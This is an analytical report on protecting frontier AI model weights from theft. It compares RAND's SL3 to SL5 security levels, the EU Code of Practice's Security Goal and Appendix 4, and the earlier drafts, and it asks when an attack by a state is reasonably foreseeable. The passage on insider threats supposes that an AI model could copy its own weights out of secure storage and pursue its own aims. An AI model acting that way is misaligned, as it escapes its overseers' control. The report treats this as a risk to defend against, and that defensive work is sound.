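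RAND lists the staff and procedures SL4 requires but does not give a price. A company would have to do much more than pay a hundred salaries. Its security team could veto product decisions, even commercially important ones. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the required review because it depends on so much outside code, so the company would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own.

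### What SL5 adds

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most routine state operations, but one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most top-priority ones.

At SL5, the company can hold the weights in two ways. It can keep them on a network with no outside connection, where several people must review and approve anything that leaves. Or it can put them in a tamper-proof module, a sealed device that runs and fine-tunes the model but has no function for releasing the weights. Similar devices already protect the master keys behind websites' security certificates. The isolated network suits training and research, and RAND expected every deployed model to use the modules.

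RAND knew of no such module for AI in 2024. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) surveyed leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked the module eighth among the field's most important tasks. They described it as something still to be designed and built.

RAND limits the data that may leave the isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, an attacker could copy out a 1-terabyte model in 20 months, or a 4-bit version of it in five. Security for a model of this size therefore depends mainly on the people who review each transfer, with the cap as a secondary safeguard, though the cap gives more protection as models grow.

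SL5 also calls for formal verification of critical hardware, which means a mathematical proof that a circuit's design meets its specification. The proof covers every possible case, including those that testers would not think to try. It does not show that the factory built the circuit as designed, and it does not rule out dangers that the specification left out.

RAND therefore also calls for restrictions on suppliers. All software must come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source, and well-informed experts, such as a government's national security community, must continue to recommend any outside hardware. This is difficult for AI companies to do alone because they depend on supply chains they don't control. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that the US Department of Commerce map these supply chains and discourage companies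 from buying components from China.

Some SL5 measures deliberately sacrifice convenience. The company has no recovery system for the keys to the weights, because it would give attackers another way in, so if a key is lost, the data is lost permanently. If the isolated network breaks down, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to repair it, even while the service is offline. The company also provides physical protection for senior managers and staff with sensitive access, since a state might threaten them.

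### Designs for SL5 since 2024

In 2024 RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and that it would probably require help from the national security community. It was not possible because nobody had yet developed several of the necessary products. Engineering work could in principle produce them, since RAND had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart and colleagues contains 43 controls in ten groups, which supplement a catalogue from NIST, the American standards agency. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 an AI company can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The draft covers only the measures that a company must start years ahead, and many others will be necessary.

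Buildings, chips and staff take the longest:

- **Buildings.** The rooms follow American rules for handling highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out.
- **Chips.** Manufacturers have to include security features before they finalise a chip's design, and development takes years. A company that waits until the chips are on sale can no longer influence them.
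- **Staff.** Companies need time to set up vetting and monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting, which lacks a government's powers and information, is good enough against top-priority operations. They also leave open how to screen people who aren't US citizens, which would matter to any European provider.

The company's SL5 network has no outside connections but may link several sites. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that use the weights directly. These machines run only tested and signed code, so researchers can't write and test programs there interactively. Each enclave occupies one building, and staff must carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

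The draft is mainly for a company whose AI systems do much of its research and whose most valuable models are used internally. It allows no publicly accessible components on the SL5 network. This seriously limits the draft's usefulness to providers under the AI Act, who by definition place models on the market and would still need another way to protect the copies that serve customers.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) comes closer to solving this problem. The design covers inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. It divides the data centre into strictly separate parts, connects them with devices that pass data in only one direction, and uses formal methods to verify the protocols between them.

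RAND now says that companies or governments could build such SL5 data centres with proven technologies, a large change from its judgement two years earlier. The claim applies only to data centres with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which RAND recommends for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so the claim does not yet rest on experience with a working facility.

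Nobody has demonstrated SL5 for a mass-market AI service. The closest thing to practical experience may come from Thiergart's team. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies.

### Who would pay?

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, argues that companies won't invest enough in security on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. He therefore proposes a two- to three-year government programme covering hardware, software, staff, facilities and shared security services.

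The programme would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much like the American national laboratories. Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without US government support. The aim is to have SL5 ready as an option rather than to impose it immediately.

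Nevo's figure is for national facilities, not for an individual provider, but it suggests that full SL5 protection for training as well as deployment is beyond many companies' means. The proposal also relies on American agencies to vet staff, share intelligence and test defences. A provider in France or Germany would need a similar arrangement with its own government or an ally.

The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important task, ahead of every technical measure. Confidential computing came fourth and partnerships between governments and companies sixth. Deterrence aims to make a state unwilling to attack, which is useful whether or not the defences would hold.

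Nevo and a co-author of the 2024 report also helped write the agenda, so it isn't independent confirmation of RAND's earlier work. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells some of the services the agenda recommends. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

### What the experts dispute

As with the attacks, RAND's interviewees disagreed most about the highest levels. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, which would make most of the measures above a waste of money. Others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation, so spending on SL5 would also be wasted. RAND's benchmarks are a compromise between these positions.

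They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND thinks better interfaces could ease the conflict, because staff who can use a model without being able to copy it pose less risk.

The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of that harm to accept for better security, so two experts could agree that a measure would stop some attacks and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

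Realistic tests could settle part of the factual question. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering. If the agencies repeatedly stole the weights from a company that fully met the SL3 benchmark, that would show that SL3 doesn't stop every attacker.

The opposite claim is harder to refute. If the agencies failed to break into an SL5 prototype, that would be evidence that strong defences make a difference. But a quarterly exercise has far less time and money than a real top-priority operation. The agencies might also hold back their best tools to avoid exposing them, and they would probably classify the results, leaving European regulators with little evidence.

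Researchers could settle some narrower disputes without testing against real state attackers. They could remove three quarters of a model's weights, compress the rest to 4 bits and measure what the model can still do. They could also record how much data a real service sends out each day. Together, these results would show whether an output limit can stop weight theft without disrupting service to customers.

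## Which attackers does the Code of Practice name?

RAND's experts disagreed about whether any defence would stop a leading state. Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice still requires companies that sign the Code to define which attackers they intend to keep out.

Commitment 6 repeats the Act's cybersecurity duty almost word for word and adds a purpose. Signatories must protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft "acceptable", as judged by the Signatories under Commitment 4. Samwald and colleagues require each Signatory to define a Security Goal under Measure 6.1 and to implement security measures that meet it under Measure 6.2.

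### The Security Goal

The Security Goal specifies the "threat actors" that a Signatory's security should protect against. It must cover non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". The word "including" introduces these groups and, according to the Code's glossary, marks a minimum. A Signatory may therefore add other attackers but can't leave out any of these groups.

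The Signatory must also take into account its models' current and expected capabilities. If a company's current model writes mediocre code but its next one will probably find software flaws better than most specialists, the company can't base its Goal on the current model alone.

The Code also requires each Signatory to estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and to describe the security measures each tier would require. A security team can use these estimates to work out how long it has to prepare. This matters most for defences against states, because secure buildings and chips take years to build.

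A Security Goal covers much less than a threat model, because it identifies the attackers but not the routes they might take or the consequences if they succeed. A Signatory could probably satisfy Measure 6.1 with a single sentence if it covered the right attackers.

### Ten people and a million euros

The glossary defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by non-state actors with roughly the following resources:

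- the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months and up to EUR 1 million for the operation
- major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks
- no existing access to the target.

These figures almost exactly match the ones Nevo and colleagues at RAND use for outsiders in class OC3, with euros in place of dollars. The match is too close to be a coincidence, although the definition doesn't mention OC3. In effect, every Signatory has to include the crime syndicates in RAND's OC3 class in its Security Goal.

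RAND classifies operations by their resources, whoever runs them, while the Code's definition also requires that the attacker is not a state. If an intelligence service assigned ten people and half a million euros to a theft, RAND would call it an OC3 operation, but it would fall outside the Code's definition. The difference rarely matters, because defences that stop ten skilled criminals should usually stop ten officials with the same tools.

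The upper limit matters more because it excludes larger criminal groups. A group with a hundred specialists and a budget of EUR 5 million is a non-state actor, but it exceeds the figures in the definition. A Signatory has to include such a group only if it counts as one of the "other expected threat actors", so the Code's fixed minimum for outside attackers stops at OC3, even for criminals.

### Insiders, including the model itself

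RAND's OC3 combines crime syndicates with malicious employees, so it is hard to tell which of the two a score applies to. The Code avoids this problem by treating insiders as a separate group. Its examples of insiders range from disgruntled employees to senior management, and its definition also covers accidental leaks.

The definition also covers AI models and AI systems. A model might copy its own weights out of the company's secure storage, which the Code calls self-exfiltration. A company that uses its models as programmers may give them access to internal code and servers, so a model pursuing its own aims could have access similar to a dishonest engineer's. The Code's measures against this include sandboxes, closed environments where the model can run programs without reaching the rest of the network. If a Signatory's model has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration,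 the Signatory normally has to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

The definition of insider threats, unlike that of external threats, doesn't limit attackers' resources or exclude states. It explicitly covers people who have infiltrated a company for industrial espionage. An agent whom a foreign intelligence service has placed in a research team fits this description, as does an engineer it has bribed.

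Every Security Goal must cover insiders, so it includes part of the state threat. RAND rates placing an agent in a company as feasible only for states. A Signatory that expects no attack by a state must still protect itself against insiders, including any sent by a state.

The definition does not quantify the insider's skill or support, so it is less clear how much protection this requires. A background check that uncovers a fraud conviction may miss a false biography an intelligence service prepared over several years. A Signatory could argue that it has covered insider threats even if its checks would catch only the person with the conviction.

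### Are states among the "other expected threat actors"?

The Code's Safety and Security chapter uses the term "non-state" but never mentions an attack by a state. A company could argue that the drafters could have named states but chose to require protection only from non-state attackers.

The wording of Measure 6.1 makes this argument weak. Once a Signatory has covered insiders and criminal groups of up to about ten people, the main attackers left are larger criminal groups and states. If "other expected threat actors" excluded states, the phrase would cover little besides larger criminal groups. The Code also requires Signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a stolen model is no less dangerous when a government has stolen it.

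The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk supports the same conclusion, because it includes a model's vulnerability to theft and the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" who might misuse the model. A company that assesses the capacity of such actors can hardly ignore the most capable ones.

The better reading is therefore that a Signatory must include a state in its Security Goal if, and only if, it expects an attack by one. The Code doesn't define "expected", so whether a Signatory must include states depends on what counts as expecting an attack.

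Signatories have a reason to interpret the word narrowly. Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet the Goal, so a company that acknowledges SL4 attackers in its Goal commits itself to more work than a competitor that leaves them out. The AI Office can counter this by asking companies that leave states out why they don't expect state attackers.

### What Appendix 4 requires

Appendix 4 lists the security measures that every Signatory must implement unless it has an adequate substitute. Its 25 objectives each have one or more measures and fall into five groups: general security, protection of the weights, control of the software that can access them, insider threats, and checks that the security works. The second and third groups concern "unreleased" weights. A 2025 draft of the Code defined these as weights the provider has not made available for public download, so a model that customers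 use only over the internet would still count as unreleased.

The table compares some of these measures with RAND's benchmarks.

| | Appendix 4 | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the network | 802.1x authentication, which checks a device or user before granting a connection | Same measure | Same measure |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Not required | Required |
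| Staff | Background checks and periodic integrity tests | Integrity tests not required | Integrity tests, plus vetting similar to that for US nuclear weapons staff |
| Outbound data | Rate limits as one possible method, without a figure | One option is a software limit of about 1% of the weights' size per year | Hardware limit of about 5% per year |
| Independent layers of defence | No number | Two | Four |
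| Security staff | A team that responds to alerts, of no fixed size | 24 people or 5% of the company, whichever is more | About 100 people |
| Suppliers | No measure for vetting them | Reviewed and reputable | Audited hardware, approved applications only |

Appendix 4 doesn't correspond to any single RAND level. Much of it is ordinary good practice, such as filtering emails and installing software updates. Some measures are more demanding, including two that RAND introduces only at SL4.

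Integrity testing is the more surprising of the two SL4 measures. A company might, for example, have a stranger offer an engineer money for access and see whether the engineer reports it. The Code applies confidential computing only "as appropriate", but it doesn't qualify integrity testing in this way. RAND associates both measures with state attackers, but they also help against criminals and dishonest employees, so including them in Appendix 4 doesn't show that the drafters had states in mind.

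Appendix 4's omissions matter more than these two measures. It doesn't require Signatories to vet hardware suppliers, build several independent layers of defence or employ anyone who has dealt with an intelligence service. All three are among the most important measures against an attacker with dozens of zero-days and influence over suppliers, so a Signatory could implement all 25 items and remain far below SL4.

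The Code allows for this, because Appendix 4 is only part of what Measure 6.2 requires. A Signatory must implement whatever is appropriate to meet its Security Goal, "including" the measures in the appendix. Those measures may be nearly sufficient if the Goal covers only criminals and insiders. A Signatory whose Goal includes a leading state has to go further and work out for itself how to do so.

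### Substitutes and staging

A Signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for instance because the original doesn't suit its organisation or computer systems. The appendix suggests a written policy restricting USB drives, but a company could instead physically disable the ports on all its machines. That would still achieve the objective of reducing the risk from malware and portable devices, and would probably do so better. The company has to justify each substitution to the AI Office.

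Signatories have less flexibility over the objectives themselves. A Signatory can choose how to prevent unauthorised access to weights in use, but it can't dismiss this objective as unimportant. However, some objectives require only a "reduction" of a risk, and the Code doesn't specify how large the reduction must be.

Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. During training, a company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint may barely be able to write a sentence, so protecting it like the finished model would slow down researchers for little benefit.

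Staging security measures becomes risky when a company underestimates its model. If the company plans to tighten security only after tests show a dangerous capability, a thief who already has access to the network may copy the weights before anyone runs the tests. The requirement to consider expected capabilities reduces this risk if the company's forecasts are good.

### What the AI Office learns

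Before a model goes on the market, its provider prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the Goal. The description must include how far the measures align with international standards or other relevant guidance. The only example the Code gives is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

A Signatory might report that it meets most of the SL3 benchmark and three of the SL4 measures. It may also choose different guidance, since the RAND report is only an example. Even so, an official could compare several Model Reports and ask why one company expects attacks by states while a similar competitor does not.

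The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. This exception could affect the passages on state attackers, for example if an American company has received classified warnings about a foreign intelligence service. The public sees less, because signatories publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove details that would weaken their security.

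### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 exempts a model with systemic risk if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes the same exemption in a sample safety framework based on the Code.

The argument for the exemption is that a thief gains little from stealing a model if a better one is available for free. An intelligence service that wanted a model for hacking would download the better one, and tighter security at the weaker model's provider would not prevent that. Without the exemption, providers would have to spend money on security that hardly reduces the danger to the public. Smaller companies would bear much of this cost, because their models are more likely to be behind the best downloadable ones.

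This argument holds only if models can be ranked from worse to better. But a model may be worse at most tasks and better at chemistry, and a thief interested in chemical weapons would care only about the chemistry. Commitment 6 doesn't specify whether a model must be inferior overall or in every respect.

In a similar case, the Code sets a more precise test. Signatories can reduce some of their work on a model that is no riskier than an earlier one, but only if it scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. Commitment 6 contains no such test, but given its purpose, a Signatory should claim the exemption only if the downloadable model is better at everything that could create a systemic risk.

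The exemption is also broader than the argument supports, because an attacker may still want to sabotage a model even when a free alternative makes stealing it pointless. An attacker who secretly altered a model used by millions of people could insert errors into their software or influence what they read. Appendix 4 includes a check for tampering with training data, but the exemption removes it along with the protections against theft.

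The exemption also raises a legal problem. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for every general-purpose model with systemic risk, with no exception for models weaker than a downloadable one, and the Code can't change the Act. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Chairs describe the chapter as specifying "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations, but for an exempt model it specifies no way of meeting the cybersecurity duty. The provider could argue that little protection is adequate where theft would do little harm, but it would have to make that argument under the Act itself.

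For state attackers, the exemption has the most effect on older and smaller models. A company whose newest model is ahead of everything available for download can't exempt that model. It may be able to exempt last year's model, but the two could still run on the same servers, and lowering their security would then endanger the newer model's weights too.

### Three drafts

Earlier drafts of the Code went much further on state-level attackers than the final version. The Chairs and Vice-Chairs published three drafts, and those from December 2024 to March 2025 contained explicit RAND levels.

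| Version | Minimum | SL4 and SL5 | State attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No level | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| December 2024 | SL3 | SL4 or above "encouraged" | If the Signatory expects them to attempt theft |
| March 2025 | SL3 or equivalent | At least SL4 required; SL5 only an example of a higher goal | If the Signatory reasonably foresees OC4 attackers |
| July 2025 (final) | No level | Not mentioned | Neither included by name nor excluded |

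The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) left companies to choose security measures in proportion to the risk. It suggested protecting the weights, controlling access, testing defences and screening for insider threats, but named no outside attackers. The Chairs evidently considered this unfinished, since they asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply at different levels of risk and how these should differ from standards in other fields.

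The first draft received 354 responses. The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed Signatories to measures in line with RAND's SL3 benchmark, designed to stop well-resourced non-state actors and insiders, but only "encouraged" them to work towards SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal their weights. The Chairs explained that people had asked for more concrete measures, and said they expected feedback on the chosen level.

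The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, turned the encouragement into an obligation. It kept SL3 as the minimum and added Measure II.7.8 for stronger attackers, which is the closest any version has come to addressing states directly. Under this measure, a Signatory that reasonably foresaw threats from OC4 attackers would have to implement security in line with at least SL4 or an equivalent, and advance research on it.

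The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentioned SL5 only in the main commitment, as an example of a higher goal. No measure specified when a Signatory would have to reach it. The requirement was "at least" SL4, even for a Signatory that foresaw a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Some companies might have written the SL3 minimum into their own policies. An earlier sample framework by METR required security that met at least RAND's SL3 goals, and stricter security for riskier models.

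The final version of the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the Vice-Chairs. It drops the obligation to implement SL4 and requires no other RAND level. The OC3 figures moved into the glossary without RAND's name, and the RAND report became an example of guidance for the Model Report.

The drafters made two other changes that affect protection against state attackers. The December and March drafts covered unpublished algorithmic insights as well as weights, while the final Commitment 6 refers to models and their infrastructure. A state that stole a company's training methods could build a similar model, and such methods are easier to steal than weights. The drafters also dropped a measure to store weights on dedicated devices, a practice included in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

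### Why did the named level disappear?

In their notes to the drafts, the Chairs attribute changes to "feedback" without identifying who gave it, and the final chapter has no notes on changes. The critics of the SL3 minimum and the SL4 obligation therefore remain anonymous, and readers can only infer their reasons.

One objection is on record, but it concerns an earlier change. In March the Chairs wrote that people had found the December measures too prescriptive. The Chairs therefore made SL3 the goal and turned the specific measures into examples, so that companies could choose their own methods.

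This objection doesn't explain the final version very well. The drafters then removed the level, made the specific measures binding again unless a company had an adequate substitute, and added new measures, including 802.1x authentication and integrity tests. A company that disliked detailed instructions would have had reason to prefer the March draft.

A more likely objection is that companies would have struggled to comply. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This is only one person's impression, but if it was roughly right in early 2025, an SL3 minimum would have put many Signatories in breach on the day they signed, and the SL4 obligation would have been even harder to meet.

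The drafters may also have been reluctant to tie the Code to a scale they didn't control. RAND's benchmarks are guidance rather than a test, so the AI Office would have had no agreed way to decide whether a Signatory had reached SL3. When the third draft appeared, the Commission reported that the Chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with flexibility to adapt as technology evolves. Citing the RAND report as an example of guidance fits that aim better than setting a fixed level.

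The final text offers some support for these last two explanations. The drafters kept the OC3 figures almost unchanged, so they still thought every company should defend itself against such attackers. But they removed the commitment to reach a particular level of defence.

The change from March to July was modest for criminals but larger for states, because nothing comparable replaced Measure II.7.8. Under the March draft, a company that reasonably foresaw an OC4 attack would have known which benchmark to aim for. Under the final Code, it must include the attacker in its Security Goal if the attack is expected, then decide for itself which measures are appropriate and defend that choice to the AI Office.

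The final Code may be stricter than the March draft in one respect. The draft required SL4 or higher, regardless of which state the company foresaw as an attacker. Measure 6.1 of the final Code covers every expected attacker, so a company that expects a top-priority operation has to include it in the Goal and can't just point to SL4.

The drafts also help to interpret "other expected threat actors". The December draft explicitly named states as the attackers a Signatory might "expect". The March draft used "reasonably foresee" instead, but the final version returned to the earlier verb. The drafters did delete the reference to states, and a company could argue that they did so on purpose. But they deleted the RAND levels in the same revision, and they could have limited Measure 6.1 to non-state actors and insiders if they had wanted to exclude states.

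## When is an attack by a state reasonably foreseeable?

Under the final Code, a Signatory includes a leading state in its Security Goal if it "expects" an attack by one. The March 2025 draft used "reasonably foresee", a phrase with a longer history in EU law. That phrase still appears in the Act and the Code, but no provision applies it directly to attackers.

| Provision | Wording | What the wording describes |
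|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | "reasonably foreseeable" | Negative effects, in the definition of systemic risk |
| AI Act, Article 3(13) | "reasonably foreseeable" | Misuse of AI systems |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Neither term | Cybersecurity of the model and its infrastructure |
| Code, Measure 1.1 | "reasonably foresee" | When a company will have a model in a higher risk tier |
| Code, Measure 4.2 | "reasonably foreseeable" | Risks that will soon be unacceptable |
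| Code, Measure 7.2 | "reasonably foreseeable" | Conditions that would undermine the case for releasing a model |
| Code, Measure 6.1 | "expected" | Threat actors, and the capabilities of future models |

In the definition of systemic risk, which the Code reprints (Samwald et al.), "reasonably foreseeable" describes harm to public security, health and similar interests. A provider could foresee that its model would help somebody attack a power grid without knowing who might steal it. Theft still matters indirectly, because a foreseeable theft has a foreseeable effect on public safety if the thief could use the model to attack hospitals. Commitment 6 requires enough security to keep that risk acceptable.

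Article 3(13), which defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", is useful only as an analogy. Someone who runs stolen weights without the provider's restrictions is misusing the model in the ordinary sense, but the definition covers AI systems, not models, and the duties that use it apply to high-risk systems such as diagnostic software.

The cybersecurity duty doesn't mention foreseeability, but a provider could hardly treat it as irrelevant. Protection can only be "adequate" against some set of threats, and nobody can prepare for a threat that no reasonable person could have foreseen.

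### What the phrase means in product law

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann traces the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" to product-safety law, including the EU's machinery rules, which have long required manufacturers to allow for predictable misuse. For example, if workers often remove the guard from a circular saw to save time, and the manufacturer should have known this, it has to take the habit into account even if the manual forbids it.

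Teichmann describes the standard as what a reasonable provider ought to predict, given current knowledge of how people behave and where they use the product. This standard is objective, so a provider can't escape it by failing to look for risks, but it doesn't have to predict what nobody in its position could have known.

Teichmann compares this to negligence in liability law, where a court considers whether the person who caused the harm should have foreseen it. The main difference is that a negligence case begins after somebody has been hurt, while the AI Act requires providers to think about foreseeable harm in advance.

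An event can be reasonably foreseeable even if it will probably never happen. Most saws never injure anyone, but every saw manufacturer should foresee injuries. A state attack could therefore be reasonably foreseeable if its probability is 30 per cent or even much lower, though EU law doesn't specify a percentage.

A deliberate attack can be foreseeable, even though product law mostly concerns users who are careless or in a hurry rather than spies who adapt to the defences. Teichmann gives the example of AI in critical infrastructure, where the developer should anticipate that malicious actors may try to manipulate the system. The example doesn't specify how capable those actors are, so it supports including deliberate attackers in general, but not SL4 or SL5 attackers in particular.

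### Does "expected" mean something narrower?

In everyday English, to expect something is to think it will happen. A company that put the chance of a state attack at 30 per cent could therefore say that it foresees the attack but doesn't expect it, and leave states out of its Security Goal.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which concerns who manages risk inside a company, using the standard methods of EU law: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. The same methods offer a way to check this reading. For Measure 6.1, the last two support a reading other than the everyday meaning.

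The surrounding text refers to "other expected threat actors", and "other" implies that criminals and insiders are also expected, for every Signatory. But nobody has shown that every provider is likely to suffer a million-euro operation by ten professional criminals. "Expected" must therefore include attackers who are unlikely to attack a particular company, just as a bank expects robbers without predicting that it will be robbed.

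The purpose of Commitment 6 is to keep systemic risks acceptable, and the Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. An unlikely theft of a model that could help build a biological weapon may therefore be a greater risk than a likely theft of a harmless model. If "expected" covered only probable attacks, a Signatory would have to prepare for the theft of the harmless model but could ignore the theft of the dangerous one.

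The two terms probably mean nearly the same thing here, and a test for one should usually work for the other. A company could argue that the drafters must have seen a difference, because they switched between the terms. That is possible, but the final Code doesn't explain the change.

Neither term comes with a test for state attackers. Three tests are plausible, one based on means and motive, one on frequency, and one on specific evidence.

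### Means and motive

An attack might count as foreseeable if some state has both the ability and a motive to carry it out. For OC4 and OC5, the ability exists by definition, so foreseeability would depend on motive.

A state doesn't need a very strong motive to mount an SL4 attack, because it runs such operations routinely. An attack at this level is reasonably foreseeable for any provider whose model a state would like to use without restrictions and can't download for free.

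An SL5 attacker needs a much stronger motive, because a state that devotes one of its top-priority operations to an AI company can't use those resources elsewhere. The companies with the most capable models could plausibly justify that choice. It is harder to explain why a state would target a company a year or two behind them instead.

The drawback of this test is that motives are hard to measure. They are also easy to suggest, because almost any large technology company has something a foreign government would want.

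### Frequency

A second approach is to look at how often such operations occur. RAND estimates that each of the most capable countries carries out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. By these estimates, SL4 attackers are common and SL5 attackers are rare.

The chance that one of these operations will target a provider depends on how many other targets the states are interested in. Suppose two states each run 100 OC4 and five OC5 operations a year and choose each target at random from a list. The table gives the chance that a company on the list faces at least one operation in a year. Apart from RAND's figure of 100, the numbers are invented for illustration.

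| Length of the list | At least one OC4 operation | At least one OC5 operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 organisations | 2% | 0.1% |
| 200 organisations | 63% | 5% |
| 50 organisations | 98% | 18% |

The answer depends far more on the length of the list than on any plausible correction to RAND's estimate. States surely don't direct all their routine operations at 50 targets, so the 98 per cent figure is unrealistic. A short list is more realistic for OC5, since those operations are by definition a state's highest priorities.

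The length of time matters too, because a company may have to protect a model's weights for years. An 18 per cent chance each year amounts to a chance of about 45 per cent over three years.

RAND's figures describe what states can do across all targets, not how many operations they direct at AI companies. SL5 attackers may also be less rare than "handful" suggests, because OC5 includes every mid-sized operation that exceeds the OC4 limits.

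### Specific evidence

Under the strictest approach, a state attack would be foreseeable only if there were specific evidence of one, such as an official warning, an earlier intrusion or an attempt to recruit an engineer.

A provider can sometimes meet this test for an SL4 attacker. States run many routine operations, so defenders catch some of them, and governments issue warnings about the groups responsible. A provider should look beyond its own network logs, because evidence about a competitor can also count. When Signatories identify risks, the Code requires them to consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, along with relevant information from the AI Office and its panel of scientific experts. Samwald and colleagues suggest research methods such as searching open sources, analysing databases of past incidents and interviewing experts.

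An attack by an SL5 attacker will rarely meet the test of reasonable foreseeability before the model is stolen. States take the greatest care to hide their most important operations, so the provider may first learn of one when somebody else is already running the model.

Evidence also seldom shows whether an attacker is SL4 or SL5. If a company finds a fake login page run by a foreign intelligence service, it learns that the service is interested, but not how much it would spend. The page might be part of a cheap operation against hundreds of companies, or the first step of something larger. Because the same state can run both kinds of operation, evidence of an SL4 attacker also makes an SL5 attacker somewhat more likely.

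### Rare attacks on a few targets

For a leading AI developer, all three tests can support including SL4 attackers, and the first two do so even if the developer has received no warning. The results differ mainly for SL5 attackers. There, the developer meets the means-and-motive test, usually fails the evidence test, and passes or fails the frequency test depending on which targets it compares itself with.

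A provider assessing whether a state attack is reasonably foreseeable should compare itself with similar targets. Most warehouses will never face a gang that spends months digging a tunnel, so an ordinary warehouse owner can ignore the possibility. The managers of a national gold reserve can't rely on the same statistics, because their building is one of the few that would justify the digging. States reserve top-priority operations for what they want most, which makes these operations rare overall but dangerous to the few organisations that have it.

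On this approach, an SL5 attacker is reasonably foreseeable for the few companies whose models are the most capable in the world, even if nobody has warned them. The case is weaker for other providers near the frontier, but specific evidence could make an SL5 attacker reasonably foreseeable for them too. Providers whose models are less capable than the best models that are free to download can normally leave SL5 attackers out of their threat models.

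Outsiders don't know how highly states rank AI models among their targets. States can run only a few SL5 operations, and they also want weapons designs, diplomatic cables and the plans of rival armies. A government could value a frontier model and still never rank it among its top five targets. Anyone who treats SL5 attackers as foreseeable is therefore judging how much a model is worth to a state. That judgement becomes easier to defend as models become more useful for hacking, weapons research and AI development.

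### Secrecy

If the experts RAND interviewed are right that highly resourced state attacks mostly stay secret, a provider that waited for public evidence would miss most of them. This may weaken the objection that a provider can't foresee what governments keep secret.

The evidence test also rewards companies for poor monitoring. Suppose two companies each think there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has broken into their network. The first company's monitoring would detect one such intrusion in ten, and the second's would detect nine in ten. If neither finds anything, they have the same clean record, but the chance of an intrusion falls only to about 47 per cent for the first company, compared with about 9 per cent for the second.

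Secrecy doesn't justify assuming the worst either. If a lack of evidence counted as a sign of successful spying, no observation could show that a company was safe. A company should raise its estimate of the risk when it finds evidence of an attack, and when it finds none, lower the estimate only as far as the quality of its monitoring justifies. This fits Teichmann's account of the standard, under which providers must research what could go wrong.

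### Hindsight

After a theft, almost everyone will think it was obviously going to happen. Investigators will find an ignored warning or a suspicious job application and forget the hundreds of others that turned out to be harmless. If regulators judged foreseeability this way, they would conclude after every successful attack that the provider should have expected it.

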